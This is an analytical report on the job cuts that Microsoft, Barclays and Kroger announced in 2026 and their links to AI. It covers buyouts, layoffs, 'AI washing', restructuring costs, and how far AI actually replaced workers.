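# AI-related job cuts at Microsoft, Barclays and Kroger in 2026

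## What the companies announced and what "AI-related" can mean

In October 2026, three large employers announced plans to shrink their workforces. On 12 October Kroger, an American supermarket chain, said it would cut 3,000 corporate (office) jobs over three years. On 22 October Barclays, a British bank, said it would cut 5,000 jobs, about 5% of its staff. On 26 October Microsoft offered about 60,000 employees money to leave voluntarily. News coverage linked all three plans to artificial intelligence (AI).

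Journalists use "AI-related job cut" loosely to mean any workforce reduction that the employer or the press links to AI. The phrase doesn't specify what the link is. Software may have taken over the work, or the employer may want to spend the payroll money on data centres. AI may also have had little to do with the decision but sounded better than the real reason.

### The Associated Press list

*Barclays is latest to redirect spending toward AI* (Chapman, 2026), published on 23 October by the news agency Associated Press (AP), lists nine companies that announced layoffs or hiring reductions during 2026 that were "tied in some way to massive spending on AI": Barclays, Kroger, Meta, Microsoft, Standard Chartered, Coinbase, Pinterest, Snap and Block. The article presents the autumn announcements as part of a series that had continued all year.

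That is a low bar, and the entries meet it in different ways. The test concerns spending, and Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, clearly fits. Its securities filing gave the shift of resources to AI-focused roles as one purpose of cutting just under 15% of its staff. Other entries concern the work itself. Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, wrote that engineers with AI now finish in days what used to take a team weeks. Standard Chartered, a bank that plans to cut more than 15% of its back-office staff by 2030, spoke of automation and AI streamlining its processes. Snap, the owner of Snapchat, is cutting about 1,000 jobs, but the passage Chapman quotes from its regulatory filing is about efficiency and reaching a profit and does not mention AI. A place on the list therefore shows little more than that somebody connected the cuts to AI.

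Many people will find the roundup first, but its Microsoft entry was out of date within three days. It describes a spring plan to offer buyouts to about 8,750 people, or 7% of the company's American workforce. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Offers Buyouts to About 7% of US Workers* (2026) had based the same number on the 125,000 employees that Microsoft had in the United States in June 2025. In October, Microsoft offered buyouts to almost seven times as many people, in four countries. AP covered that offer in a separate story, *Microsoft offers a quarter of its global workforce voluntary buyouts* (Chapman, 2026), which puts the number at 60,000, about 27% of roughly 223,000 employees worldwide. It also reports 4,800 job cuts from July that the roundup left out.

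### How AI can lead to a job cut

Companies rarely give AI as their only reason for job cuts. AP's *From Cisco to Block, more companies are pointing to AI* found that most still cite restructuring or economic conditions as well, often in vague terms. Such statements can combine several different links between AI and job cuts, so it helps to name each link separately.

**Task substitution** means that software now does work that the departing employees did. This is probably what most people understand by AI taking someone's job. It is also the easiest link to check, because the employer should be able to identify the work. Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) reports that the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas and the labour-market data company Lightcast apply roughly this standard, saying that a plan must name the work AI changes. Armstrong's post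 partly meets it. He named writing and shipping code, but the passages in AP's roundup do not connect gains in that work to particular jobs among the 14% that Coinbase cut.

**Anticipated substitution** means that the employer cuts jobs now because it expects AI to do the work later. CPA Practice Advisor's *Companies Are Warming Up to Saying AI is the Reason* described executives in late 2025 who presented a flat or shrinking workforce as preparation for an economy that relies more on AI. Armstrong's statement that Coinbase was adjusting "early and deliberately" also fits this category. Any plan that runs for several years must involve some anticipated substitution, because a company like Standard Chartered cannot know in 2026 what its software will be able to do in 2029.

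**Budget reallocation** means the employer moves money from payroll to AI equipment, software or specialists, whether or not AI takes over the laid-off employees' work. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave the example of Intuit, an accounting software maker, which laid off about 3,000 people in May to put more resources into projects including its AI platform. The previous summer, Fortune (2025) judged that spending on AI was a more common factor in technology layoffs than replacement by AI.

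Much of this money goes on capital expenditure, which is spending on long-lived assets such as data centres and chips. Companies deduct the cost of these assets from profit over several years, but they deduct most salaries in full in the year they pay them. A company that has built a lot therefore faces years of charges it can no longer avoid, and payroll is one of the larger costs it can still reduce quickly. This gives it a reason to cut staff even in departments where nobody uses AI.

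Some counts are broader still. Layoffs.fyi, a website that tracks job losses in technology, includes layoffs that respond to what Lee, in *AI Layoffs Tracker*, calls "AI-driven market disruption", as well as those that fund AI or replace people with it. An example would be a company that sells homework help and cuts staff after losing its subscribers to chatbots, even if it doesn't use AI itself. Microsoft's explanation for its July cuts came close to this. In *The latest in our company transformation*, Coleman told staff that customers' needs and business models were shifting, and that AI was not replacing the eliminated roles.

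### One department, two departures

An invented case illustrates the differences. A furniture wholesaler employs ten clerks, who each check 1,000 supplier invoices a month. Six months later it employs eight, and in a memo to staff, the company attributes the reduction to its move to AI.

An example of task substitution would be if the wholesaler installed software that reads invoices and matches them to orders, and the software cleared 2,000 a month without help while the eight clerks did the same work as before.

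Suppose instead that the software is still on trial and clears 50 invoices a month. The managers expect it to reach 2,000 by next year and have already let two clerks go. Until it does, the remaining eight each have to process almost 1,250 invoices a month, or suppliers wait longer for their money. This is anticipated substitution, and it adds the risk that the software falls short and the wholesaler has to hire again or live with the backlog.

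The link can also be budget reallocation. In this case, the wholesaler has no invoice software and has spent the two salaries on an AI system that forecasts demand for the sales team. The remaining clerks are as overworked as in the case of the failed trial, but better forecasts won't relieve them because the system isn't meant to process invoices.

In another possible case, the wholesaler has lost a fifth of its trade, so only 8,000 invoices arrive each month and eight clerks are enough, but the company still attributes the cuts to AI in its memo. This is **AI washing**, which means naming AI as the reason for cuts that the employer made mainly for other reasons.

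All of these versions look alike from outside, because in each one the department went from ten to eight and the memo mentioned AI. Telling them apart would take internal information, such as how many invoices the software cleared on the day the clerks left, how many came in, and where the two salaries went. With any real announcement, it helps to ask what would have happened if the company had never heard of AI. The two clerks would probably have kept their jobs in every version except the one with the lost trade. Real cases are messier, since one clerk might go because of the software and the other because of the lost trade.

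### The suspicion of AI washing

The market research firm Forrester popularized the term "AI washing" in a January 2026 report. Forrester wrote, as quoted by Futurism, that many companies that announced AI-related layoffs had no "mature, vetted AI applications" ready to fill the roles, and it described AI washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". Fortune (2026) defined the term more broadly to include layoffs made in premature anticipation of gains from AI.

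The broader use of "AI washing" blurs the difference between a company that cuts jobs early because it sincerely but wrongly expects the software to work, and one that hired too many people and blames AI. Both may end up rehiring, but only the second gave a false reason. Forrester's wording is also hard to apply to a cut that pays for chips, because the cut is financially motivated and yet AI really is the cause. Such a cut counts as washing if the company said that AI now does the work, but not if it said that it needed the money for data centres.

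Companies have a motive for AI washing. Enrico Moretti, an economist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls AI "an easy way out" for technology executives who would rather talk about efficiency than admit that they overhired (quoted from the Financial Times in PYMNTS's *Tech Titans Slash 140K Jobs as AI Spending Soars*). But employers can also have reasons to hide AI's role. Andy Challenger, of Challenger, Gray & Christmas, told CFO Dive he suspected that some AI job cuts were being labeled "technological update" because companies did not want press attention. Corporate statements can therefore understate AI's role as well as overstate it, and correcting only for AI washing would bias the answer toward understatement.

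### Layoffs, buyouts and jobs that nobody fills

Employers can take a department from ten people to eight by several routes, and headlines tend to call all of them job cuts.

In a layoff, called redundancy in Britain, the employer ends the job. In a voluntary buyout, the employer offers pay and benefits to employees who choose to leave, and only those who accept count as departures. An employment lawyer named Moran told Fortune (2026) that buyouts appeal to employers because layoffs can require them to assess each person's skills and performance to reduce the risk of lawsuits, while a buyout lets them shrink without telling anyone that they did a bad job. A buyout may pay no more than a layoff; *Microsoft buyouts* (Stan, 2026) reported that Microsoft's October package matches its standard severance. The choice is also not always entirely free, because an employee who turns down an offer may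 wonder whether a layoff will come next.

Attrition reduces staff more slowly, as people retire or resign and the employer does not replace them. Employers can also leave vacancies unfilled, which matters a lot to job seekers but does not put any current employee out of work. Meta, the owner of Facebook, will reportedly leave about 6,000 jobs unfilled on top of its layoffs, and Snap has dropped 300 open roles.

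The headline figures cannot be meaningfully added together. The October announcements by Kroger, Barclays and Microsoft total 68,000 jobs, but 60,000 of those are voluntary exit offers from Microsoft. Employees have until December to decide, and those who accept will leave on 31 December (Millward, 2026, *Microsoft Confirms About 60,000 Employees Eligible For Voluntary Exit Offer*). On 12 November, *Microsoft Lists 60,000 Microsoft Layoffs as Tech Cuts Top 200,000* (Rhodes, 2026) already counted all 60,000 as layoffs.

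The spring offer suggests how large that error could be. Coleman said more than 30% of those eligible accepted it, which would mean somewhat over 2,600 departures if 8,750 people were eligible, as Bloomberg estimated. The same rate may not apply to the October offer, because the spring programme was a retirement scheme with eligibility based partly on length of service, while the October offer covers a much larger and more varied group.

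Adding up the figures also mixes time periods and can count some people twice. Kroger's 3,000 job cuts are spread over three years, while Barclays' 5,000 include about 1,000 jobs that had already gone when the bank announced the plan, according to Newsradio WOOD's *Barclays To Cut 5K Jobs Because Of AI* (2026). Someone who declined Microsoft's spring offer could be among the 60,000 who received the autumn one. Employees whose roles are eliminated may also stay with the company. Coleman wrote that Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year.

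Percentages can also mislead, because companies and reporters calculate them from different workforces. *Kroger To Cut 37% Of Corporate Jobs* (McIntyre, 2026) puts Kroger's planned cut of 3,000 jobs at 37% of its corporate jobs. The same cut is less than 1% of Kroger's 409,000 employees, most of whom work outside the corporate offices.

The table lists the October plans, Microsoft's two earlier rounds of cuts, and the cuts at Meta and the payments company Block. Most of the figures come from Chapman's two AP stories.

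| Company | Number announced | Share of which workforce | Period | Compulsory or voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kroger | 3,000 jobs | 37% of corporate jobs (McIntyre); under 1% of all employees | Three years from October 2026 | Layoffs |
| Barclays | 5,000 jobs | About 5% of all employees | About 1,000 gone by 22 October, more by the end of 2026 (Newsradio WOOD) | AP gives no split between redundancies and other departures |
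| Microsoft, October | About 60,000 offers | About 27% of all employees | Departures on 31 December 2026 (Millward) | Voluntary |
| Microsoft, July | About 4,800 jobs | About 2.1% of all employees | Announced July 2026 | Layoffs |
| Microsoft, spring | About 8,750 offers | About 7% of employees in the United States | Offers planned for early May 2026 | Voluntary |
| Meta | About 8,000 jobs, plus about 6,000 left unfilled | About 10% of all employees, not counting the unfilled jobs | Announced April 2026 | Layoffs |
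| Block | More than 4,000 jobs | About 40% of all employees | Announced in 2026 | Layoffs |

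## Microsoft: a voluntary exit offer to 60,000 employees

Microsoft's three workforce reductions in 2026 were an early retirement offer in the spring, layoffs in July and the voluntary exit offer in October. The October offer covers by far the most employees, but the company expects fewer than 3,000 of the 60,000 eligible to leave.

### The spring retirement programme

Microsoft announced its voluntary retirement programme on 23 April. A person familiar with the plan told Bloomberg that the company had never done buyouts on this scale. According to HCAMag's *Microsoft offers to buy out 7% of its workforce*, an employee's age and years of service had to add up to at least 70, so a 52-year-old with 18 years at the company met this threshold. The programme covered employees up to the level of senior director and excluded anyone on a sales incentive plan.

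Eligible employees were due to receive the details on 7 May and had 30 days to decide. The package seems to have been generous. The title of Rallies' *Microsoft offers up to 39 weeks pay and five years healthcare* gives the maximum terms. Rallies is an investor news feed and a weak source for this, but the programme's expected cost also suggests generous terms. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, put it at $900 million, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft’s Voluntary Retirement Offer*.

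The acceptance rate of just over 30% implies about 2,600 departures. Millward puts the number at around 3,000, which would require a rate of about 34%.

Microsoft acknowledged in its July results that the programme had cost less than expected. Fewer people may have accepted than it had planned for, or those who accepted may have had shorter service or lower pay. If 2,600 people had shared the full $900 million, each departure would have cost about $345,000, so the true average was probably lower. That is still a lot per person, which matters for the comparison with October, when the terms were more ordinary.

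Amy Coleman, Microsoft's chief people officer, presented the spring changes as a way to move faster and simplify operations. In the memo that announced the retirement programme, Microsoft also cut the number of pay levels from nine to five and gave managers more freedom to award stock to longtime employees, whatever their current performance ratings. The company was paying some veterans to leave while making it easier to reward those who stayed, which suggests it wanted people who were ready to retire to do so, rather than simply to get rid of expensive older staff.

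### The July layoffs

Coleman announced the 4,800 layoffs on 6 July, about a month after the decision period for the retirement programme should have ended. Coleman said most of the layoffs were in the commercial business and Xbox, the video game division.

Coleman did not say how many cuts fell in each. ABC News' *Microsoft offers quarter of global workforce voluntary buyouts* (2026), which carries the AP's report, mentions "a large number" at Xbox. Herrera (2026) writes in *Microsoft offers buyouts to nearly 30% of workforce in ongoing AI shift* that most of the recent cuts centred on Xbox. Coleman's wording is compatible with that, but it would also fit an even split or larger cuts in the commercial business.

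The cuts in the commercial business came a week after Microsoft launched Frontier Company, a unit that places its engineers alongside customers to help them get new technology running. Xbox, meanwhile, was restructuring, and four of its game studios were to move to new management. Coleman listed the studio transfers among the company's efforts to limit job losses, so the 4,800 figure probably excludes those studios' employees. If they leave Microsoft's payroll, the company will shrink by more than the number of layoffs.

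Microsoft was also still hiring. At the end of June 2026 it had 5,000 fewer employees than a year earlier, even though it had announced 9,000 layoffs in July 2025 alone. If most of the people laid off left within the year, Microsoft must have hired several thousand more people than it lost through resignations, retirements and other departures. Some of the layoffs probably made room for different kinds of employees.

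### Did AI replace the people laid off in July?

Coleman wrote that the eliminated roles "are not being replaced by AI", then added that AI was changing how work gets done and could now automate some everyday tasks.

These statements are compatible, but the first is narrower than it looks. Suppose AI tools save each member of a five-person team a fifth of the working week. Four people can now do the work of five, and the company lets one go. No software has taken over that person's job, so a manager could truthfully say that AI did not replace anybody, but without the tools the team would still have five members. Coleman did not say that this had happened at Microsoft, but her wording does not rule it out.

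Microsoft's incentives reveal little about whether its denial was candid or tactful, and the pattern of the cuts is better evidence. The company sells AI to businesses, so claiming that AI had taken over the work of 4,800 employees would have helped advertise its products. The claim would also have frightened the remaining staff, and perhaps the office workers at other companies whom Microsoft wants to use Copilot, its AI assistant.

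That pattern mostly supports Coleman. If AI had taken over a lot of work at Microsoft, the losses would probably have been spread across many departments and concentrated in jobs AI does well, such as programming or routine office work. Instead, they were concentrated in two parts of the company that were already reorganising. This counts against AI taking over workers' tasks as the main cause, but it is not strong evidence. Game studios employ many programmers, Coleman did not break the cuts down by occupation, and she also wrote that engineering teams across the company would change their structure and priorities.

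Xbox's poor performance is the clearest explanation for the layoffs other than AI. Herrera describes Xbox as a struggling unit that has hurt Microsoft's financial performance, and Phil Spencer, its longtime head, retired earlier in 2026. Microsoft would have reason to cut jobs there even without AI. The rest of the company was doing well, and its share price reached an all-time high in October, so a general shortage of money can't explain the layoffs.

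Even so, AI may have added to Xbox's troubles. ABC News reports that investment in data centres has raised the price of memory chips and processors, both of which games consoles need. Xbox also has to compete for money inside a company that spent $115.9 billion on property and equipment in the year to June 2026. None of the coverage ties the July layoffs to component prices, though, and a healthier games division could probably have absorbed the higher prices.

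AI probably mattered more in the commercial business, though mainly as a product to sell. That would fit Coleman's explanation that customers' needs were shifting. Engineers who can get a customer's AI system working are worth more to Microsoft than they were a few years ago, and some people who did older kinds of commercial work are worth less. Without AI, many of those jobs might have survived, even though no software now does them.

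Coleman's denial also doesn't rule out budget reallocation. She described the changes as matching investment and people to the company's priorities, which could include moving money from payroll to AI. Millward reports that in October the investment bank KeyBanc attributed the new exit offer to Microsoft's efforts to protect its profit margins as the cost of AI infrastructure rises. KeyBanc also put revenue per employee at $1.5 million, up from $1.1 million a year earlier. That increase doesn't show that AI made the staff more productive, because renting out computing capacity can bring in a lot of revenue with few extra employees.

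### Who can take the October offer

The Voluntary Exit Offer of 26 October is open to employees in the United States, Canada, Britain and India at level 70 or below on Microsoft's internal scale. Stan reports that level 70 includes general managers and some people with vice president titles, but not corporate vice presidents. Microsoft set no minimum age or length of service, and performance does not affect eligibility.

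Eligibility depends more on an employee's team than on their rank, because business leaders decided whether their own organisations would take part. Microsoft has not published a complete list, and it told eligible employees by individual email. The table combines the reports by Stan and by Devadasan (2026), in *Microsoft offers exit packages to 60,000 employees*.

| Taking part | Not taking part |
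|---|---|
| Copilot and AI Experiences | Sales and the commercial business |
| CoreAI | Marketing |
| Windows + Devices | Security |
| Xbox | Quantum computing |
| Finance | Some engineering groups and data centre staff |
| Human resources | Some other corporate functions |

The left-hand column may simply reflect that some leaders wanted room to adjust their teams and others could not risk losing people at random. It includes the teams that build Microsoft's AI products, which doesn't fit the idea that the company is shedding its old businesses to pay for AI. It also doesn't look like a list of jobs that AI has taken over, because Xbox and Windows + Devices appear alongside finance and human resources, which do contain office work that companies hope to automate.

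Microsoft's treatment of sales staff supports this reading. The spring programme excluded employees on sales incentive plans, and the October offer excludes the whole sales organisation. Yet a large part of July's compulsory cuts fell on the commercial business. Microsoft was willing to lose people there but wanted to choose who left. With a voluntary offer, employees make that choice, and the best salespeople are likely to have the best offers from other companies.

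### What the offer pays

The offer is Microsoft's standard severance package. It includes a payment based on length of service and level, continued vesting of stock awards (employees keep receiving shares the company promised them earlier), health care for a fixed period and help finding new work. The minimum payment in the United States is eight weeks' pay, which is the only amount Microsoft's spokesperson gave Herrera. Terms vary by country because employment laws differ. Employees learned their own figures from the emails.

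Most reports put the deadline in the first week of December. Ingham (2026), in *Microsoft staff have until 9 December to decide on exit offer*, gives a slightly later date for employees in Britain.

### How many people will leave

When Herrera asked how many of the 60,000 would accept, the company's spokesperson pointed to similar programmes at other large technology companies, where 3% to 5% of employees had taken the offer. Devadasan, citing Fortune, reports that Microsoft expects fewer than 5% to accept. Hood told employees there were so many opportunities to grow inside the company that she expected very few people to leave.

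Small differences in the rate change the result a lot, because the pool is so large.

| Share of the 60,000 who accept | Departures | Share of all Microsoft staff | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1,800 | 0.8% | Low end at other technology companies (Herrera) |
| 5% | 3,000 | 1.3% | Upper limit of Microsoft's expectation (Devadasan) |
| 30% | 18,000 | 8.1% | The spring rate, which Millward applied as an assumption |

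The 18,000 figure is a calculation, not a forecast. *Microsoft makes new ‘voluntary exit’ offer* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the company expects a much smaller share to accept than in the spring. That would put October's departures close to or below the spring total, despite the much larger pool.

There are good reasons to believe this. Some of the people eligible in the spring would already have been thinking about retirement, but health care was an obstacle because most Americans can't join Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, until they turn 65. If Rallies has the terms right, five years of cover would have insured a 60-year-old until then, whereas a 35-year-old engineer who takes the October offer needs another job.

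The October terms also give employees little reason to accept, even if they expect to lose their jobs. An employee whose severance would be worth 20 weeks' pay would leave on 31 December with that amount if she accepted. If she declined and Microsoft laid her off at the start of July, she would earn about 26 weeks' salary before leaving and then receive at least the same 20 weeks' pay.

The offer is more attractive to someone who already has a job lined up for January, who would have resigned with nothing and can now collect 20 weeks' pay. It is also more attractive to an employee who fears that Microsoft will make its severance terms worse, or that thousands of former colleagues will be looking for work at the same time next summer. But for most people the offer rewards a decision they had already made. Coleman's memo, as quoted by Herrera, similarly describes the intended audience as employees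 "who may be considering a future outside the company". This limited appeal probably explains the low expected uptake better than Hood's point about opportunities to grow.

The offer may reduce the workforce by less than the number of employees who accept it. If 5% of the eligible employees would resign in an ordinary year, for example, that would be 3,000 people, the most Microsoft expects to accept. If these were largely the same people, the company would have paid severance for them to leave sooner than they otherwise would, and the lasting effect on its size would depend on whether it replaced them.

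Even if every departure is counted, Microsoft's reductions in 2026 are smaller than one would expect from the October headline. About 2,600 retirements, 4,800 layoffs and up to 3,000 voluntary exits add up to at most about 10,400 people, or a little under 5% of the workforce. The company laid off more than 15,000 people in 2025.

### Microsoft's case for voluntary exits

In her October post, *Introducing a Voluntary Exit Offer*, Coleman wrote that the programme would create flexibility for the company and give employees more ways "to shape their next chapter". She presented it as an experiment that built on the retirement programme, and said Microsoft would learn from it. Millward notes that the post does not mention AI. The headlines' link between the offer and AI comes from Microsoft's spending and from analysts such as KeyBanc.

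Flexibility here means that a team can shrink without the company choosing whom to dismiss. *Microsoft gives eligible employees an exit option* (Malinga, 2026) describes the offer as a way for business units to adjust their staffing without relying only on compulsory redundancies. The spring retirements offer some evidence that this works, as they reduced the number of people Microsoft laid off in July, according to GeekWire, as cited by Millward. Coleman wrote that month that the company would keep exploring similar approaches.

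Employees are better off with the choice than without it, provided that refusing carries no penalty. Domenique Camacho Moran, the employment lawyer Fortune interviewed about the spring programme, described buyouts as a way to support good and loyal workers and spare them a layoff. Her firm represents large employers, so she sees buyouts mainly from their side. Still, an employee who wants to leave does better by taking the buyout than by resigning, and each volunteer may save the job of a colleague who wants to stay.

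The offer is also cheap for Microsoft if it intends to shrink a team anyway, because a voluntary exit costs about the same as a layoff and probably does less damage to morale. The main risk is losing people the company would rather keep. Business leaders can limit that risk by keeping whole teams out, but within a participating team Microsoft can't reserve the offer for weaker performers.

### Whether layoffs may follow

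With so few people likely to accept the offer, it is unclear whether Microsoft will turn to layoffs next. Windows Central asked in the headline of *Microsoft extends voluntary exit program to 60,000 employees* whether they were "around the corner". Employees who turn the offer down have reason to wonder too, since the spring programme did not prevent compulsory cuts. The 4,800 layoffs were announced in the same post as the news that more than 30% had accepted early retirement.

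Coleman wrote in that post that there would be "more changes ahead" and that other parts of the business would need to make changes similar to those in the commercial organisation and Xbox. She did not name the other parts, but they could be some of the teams in the October offer. Several of those teams, including Windows + Devices, finance and human resources, are outside the two organisations where most of the July cuts were made.

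Some analysts also think that Microsoft still employs more people than it needs. Devadasan reports that Joseph Phillips, an economist at Seattle University, told Fortune that the workforce had grown rapidly during the pandemic and remained relatively high after several rounds of cuts. Phillips saw the company adjusting its staff to new business priorities. AI plays a much smaller part in this explanation than in KeyBanc's. If Microsoft is still correcting for the hiring of 2020 and 2021, it would have had to shed some staff even without AI, and fewer than 3,000 departures won't be enough. If it is protecting its margins from the cost of AI infrastructure, the pressure to cut staff will last as long as that cost does. Either way, Microsoft will still have reason to make further cuts after the December deadline.

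The timing of any layoffs is harder to guess. Microsoft's financial year begins on 1 July, and its largest recent rounds came in May 2025, July 2025 and July 2026, which suggests that it makes many of these decisions when it sets its annual budget. If so, employees can infer little about the date of the next round from when the exit offer ends. Hood's remark that she expected very few people to leave could be reassuring, since a company that urgently needed thousands of departures would presumably have offered more than standard severance. It could also mean that Microsoft never saw the voluntary offer as its main way of reducing staff.

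On 4 December, Devadasan was still reporting expected acceptances rather than a count, and British employees had five more days to decide. Microsoft has no obvious duty to publish the number of acceptances. In the spring, it took about a month after the decision period to give a rough percentage. Its results for the quarter to December, normally published in late January, may indicate the cost, as the July results did for the retirement programme.

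## Barclays: 5,000 jobs to go by the end of 2026

When Barclays published its third-quarter results on 22 October, it said it expected to reduce its staff by about 5,000 by the end of the year, whereas Microsoft left the size of its October reduction largely to its employees. Barclays executives linked the plan to AI, but when reporters asked how many of the cuts were due to AI, the chief executive gave no number and attributed most of the savings so far to other factors.

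### The timetable and the places affected

Ingham (2026) reports in *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs as it rolls out AI* that about 1,000 of the jobs had already gone in the first half of the year. Anna Cross, the bank's finance director, told reporters that the rest would go by the end of December, according to a Reuters report carried by Business Standard, *Barclays to cut 5,000 jobs in AI-led cost drive* (2026). That leaves about 4,000 for the second half, and Barclays announced the total with ten weeks of the year left.

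Some of the 4,000 probably knew by then. In its accounts for July to September, Barclays recorded a £201 million charge for "structural cost actions", its term for one-off spending that makes the bank cheaper to run. Companies normally record severance costs once they have committed to the cuts, often before anyone leaves.

Cameron (2026) reports in *AI is coming for bankers* that the cuts will be worldwide and will affect the bank's United Kingdom arm most. This probably means Barclays UK, the division that serves British households and small businesses. Even if Cameron is right, many of the lost jobs could be in India, where Barclays has large technology and operations centres. If a developer there maintains the British mobile banking app, for example, the British division may bear the cost of the job and would save money by cutting it. None of the coverage breaks down the 5,000 by country.

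### What the 60% measures

Most reports, including those from Chapman and Business Standard, say that about 60% of the job cuts will fall on support functions, the staff who serve the rest of the company. That would mean about 3,000 jobs.

Cross's own words were slightly different. Bot Mutiny's *Barclays Cuts 5,000 Jobs as Executives Cite AI Gains* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage, reports that she gave the expected reduction of about 5,000 full-time employees and then added that "around 60% of the group actions relate to support functions". EconoTimes' *Barclays Expects Workforce Reduction of About 5,000 in Cost Drive* (2026) points out that the 60% is not a share of the workforce reduction.

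EconoTimes has the better reading. Barclays uses "actions" for its restructuring measures and reports their cost in pounds, so the 60% is most likely a share of the restructuring money. Reporters probably applied it to jobs because Cross had mentioned the 5,000 employees one sentence earlier, but the share of money can differ widely from the share of jobs. If removing a support job costs £50,000, removing any other job costs £100,000, and 60% of the money goes on support functions, they account for 75% of the lost jobs. If the two costs are reversed, they account for only 43%. Some of the spending may also remove no jobs, for example if the bank pays to leave an office early.

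So 3,000 support jobs is a reasonable guess, but Barclays didn't give that figure. The number of developers among them is even less certain, because Cross mentioned developers only as one of the groups included.

### Why the bank wants fewer developers

Software developers count as support staff at a bank because its customers pay for loans, accounts and trades. At Microsoft, developers make the product. When programmers become more productive, a software company can sell the extra output, while a bank mostly uses its software internally and may prefer to reduce its payroll.

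Cross said there would be fewer developers "as AI makes our people more productive". This is the closest the Barclays plan comes to task substitution, because she named both an occupation and a mechanism. Reuters called it one of the clearest signs yet from a big bank that AI lets firms reduce staff in such roles, which seems fair for developers. But Cross did not say how much more productive they had become, or how many would leave as a result. It is also unclear whether she meant her remark about AI to cover the other support functions. EconoTimes takes the more cautious reading and connects it only to the developers.

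Barclays also has a reason other than AI to need fewer developers. Its chief executive, C. S. Venkatakrishnan, has spent years on what he calls modernising and harmonising the bank's systems, and fewer separate systems take fewer people to maintain.

An invented example shows how hard it is to separate the two causes. A bank employs 60 developers, 20 for each of its three customer databases. It merges the databases into one, which needs 25 developers, so 35 jobs go. It then introduces AI tools that let each developer do 25% more work, so 20 people can do the work of 25 and another five jobs go. AI appears to account for five of the 40 lost jobs.

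If the bank had introduced the tools first, 48 developers could have done the work of 60, so AI would have accounted for 12 of the job cuts and the merger for the other 28. The bank ends up with 20 developers and the same tools in either order, but AI's share of the cuts is more than twice as large when the tools come first. When both changes happen at once, as they have at Barclays, even an honest manager with full records couldn't give a single correct number for the jobs lost to AI.

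### What the cuts cost and what they save

The table puts together the main figures from the results and the coverage.

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Structural cost actions taken | £201 million | July to September 2026 |
| Further structural cost actions planned | About £300 million | October to December 2026 |
| Gross efficiency savings expected | More than £1.1 billion | 2027 |
| Total costs forecast | About £18.5 billion | 2026 |
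| Total costs forecast | About £18.4 billion | 2027 |
| Pre-tax profit | £2.322 billion, up 12% | July to September 2026 |
| Additional share buyback | £500 million | Announced 22 October 2026 |

In July, Barclays expected to spend up to £300 million on structural cost actions in the second half of the year, according to AJ Bell's *Barclays quarterly profit beats hopes but higher costs peg back shares*. By October, the figure for the same six months had risen to about £500 million. *巴克莱宣布裁员5000人，英国工会斥其以AI为借口抛弃员工* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news agency Cailian Press (财联社), puts the full-year restructuring cost at about £600 million. That would average £120,000 for each of the 5,000 departures if all of it paid for them, and less if some of the money went on other things.

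Investors gave Barclays a reason to cut costs further. AJ Bell reports that second-quarter operating costs rose 8.7% to £4.51 billion, above the £4.36 billion analysts had expected, and that the shares fell 4.2%. Cailian Press describes the job cuts as an important part of an effort to control spending after the half-year results disappointed shareholders. A bank in this position would want to cut staff even if its developers had no AI tools.

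The 5,000 job cuts probably account for less than half of the £1.1 billion that Barclays expects to save in 2027. They could account for all of it only if each job cost the bank £220,000 a year, which is implausible for a programme weighted towards support staff, especially if many of them are in India. If the average cost were £80,000, including pension contributions and other employment costs, the cuts would save £400 million. The rest would have to come from elsewhere. EconoTimes lists standardised data, upgraded infrastructure and better-aligned processes as parts of the programme, but Barclays has not said how much each contributes. Some of these may save money by removing suppliers or old computer systems, while others may reduce the need for staff and so overlap with the 5,000 job cuts.

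The savings are also gross, so they don't allow for increases in other costs. Barclays forecasts that its total costs will fall by only about £100 million between 2026 and 2027. If it saves £1.1 billion, its other costs must rise by about £1 billion. Pay rises, inflation and investment will each account for some of that increase. *巴克莱银行第三季度利润总额73.7亿英镑，不及市场预估* (杨, 2026) reports that the bank's results presentation described the cost actions as a way to free money to invest. Budget reallocation is therefore part of the plan, though Barclays hasn't disclosed how much of the investment is in AI. Barclays is a weaker example of reallocation than Microsoft, since a bank doesn't build data centres on a similar scale.

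Neither the rise in quarterly profit nor its shortfall against forecasts explains the cuts well. Profit rose 12% but missed the £2.4 billion that analysts expected, mainly because income from trading bonds, currencies and commodities fell 19%. Barclays had begun cutting jobs months before that bad quarter. The higher profit doesn't prove that the cuts were unnecessary from the bank's point of view, because good results helped to pay for them. Barclays had told investors in the summer that it would use part of its strong first-half profit for further cost actions. But the profit and the £500 million buyback do show that the bank didn't have to cut staff to stay solvent.

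### "Driven by AI" or "icing on the cake"

The bank's official explanation, as Chapman quotes it, was that it sought "organisational simplification and technology change efficiency driven by AI". Venkatakrishnan played down AI's role the same day, telling reporters that it was "the icing on the cake, not the cake".

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. In banking, "change" usually means projects that build or alter systems, as opposed to keeping existing ones running. "Technology change efficiency" therefore probably means doing such projects, which are developers' work, more cheaply. On this reading, AI drives that efficiency, and organisational simplification is a separate item. Cross made a similar distinction when, according to Cailian Press, she told analysts that the second-half restructuring involved both a simpler organisation and the effects of AI.

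When reporters asked Venkatakrishnan how many of the cuts were directly due to AI, he said "deep investments" in technology and simpler processes were behind "the bulk of the efficiency gains that you've seen so far", according to Bot Mutiny. He added that AI had an important role and might have a more important one in future.

Venkatakrishnan's answer is good evidence that AI was not the main reason for the savings up to October, because he passed up an easy opportunity to impress investors with AI. It is weaker evidence about the 4,000 jobs still to be cut, since he was describing gains already made and the later cuts could depend more on AI than the first 1,000 did. He also had reasons to play AI down, since a union was about to object and his remaining staff were listening. And he has overseen the technology investments since well before the bank had useful AI tools, so he was crediting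 his own strategy.

The press often reported only half of this. Cameron quotes Venkatakrishnan on using "AI at scale" under a headline about AI coming for bankers. According to Cailian Press, that same sentence ended with the remark about the icing on the cake.

Barclays also cut 5,000 jobs in 2023 (Fortune, 2024). Late that year, when the union Unite revealed a plan to cut 900 British jobs, a spokesperson told Finextra that the bank was reducing its management layers and improving its "technology and automation capabilities". Apart from the mention of AI, the bank's 2026 statement gives almost the same explanation for the same number of cuts. Few banks can have relied much on AI coding tools in 2023, so Barclays evidently doesn't need them to make cuts of this size.

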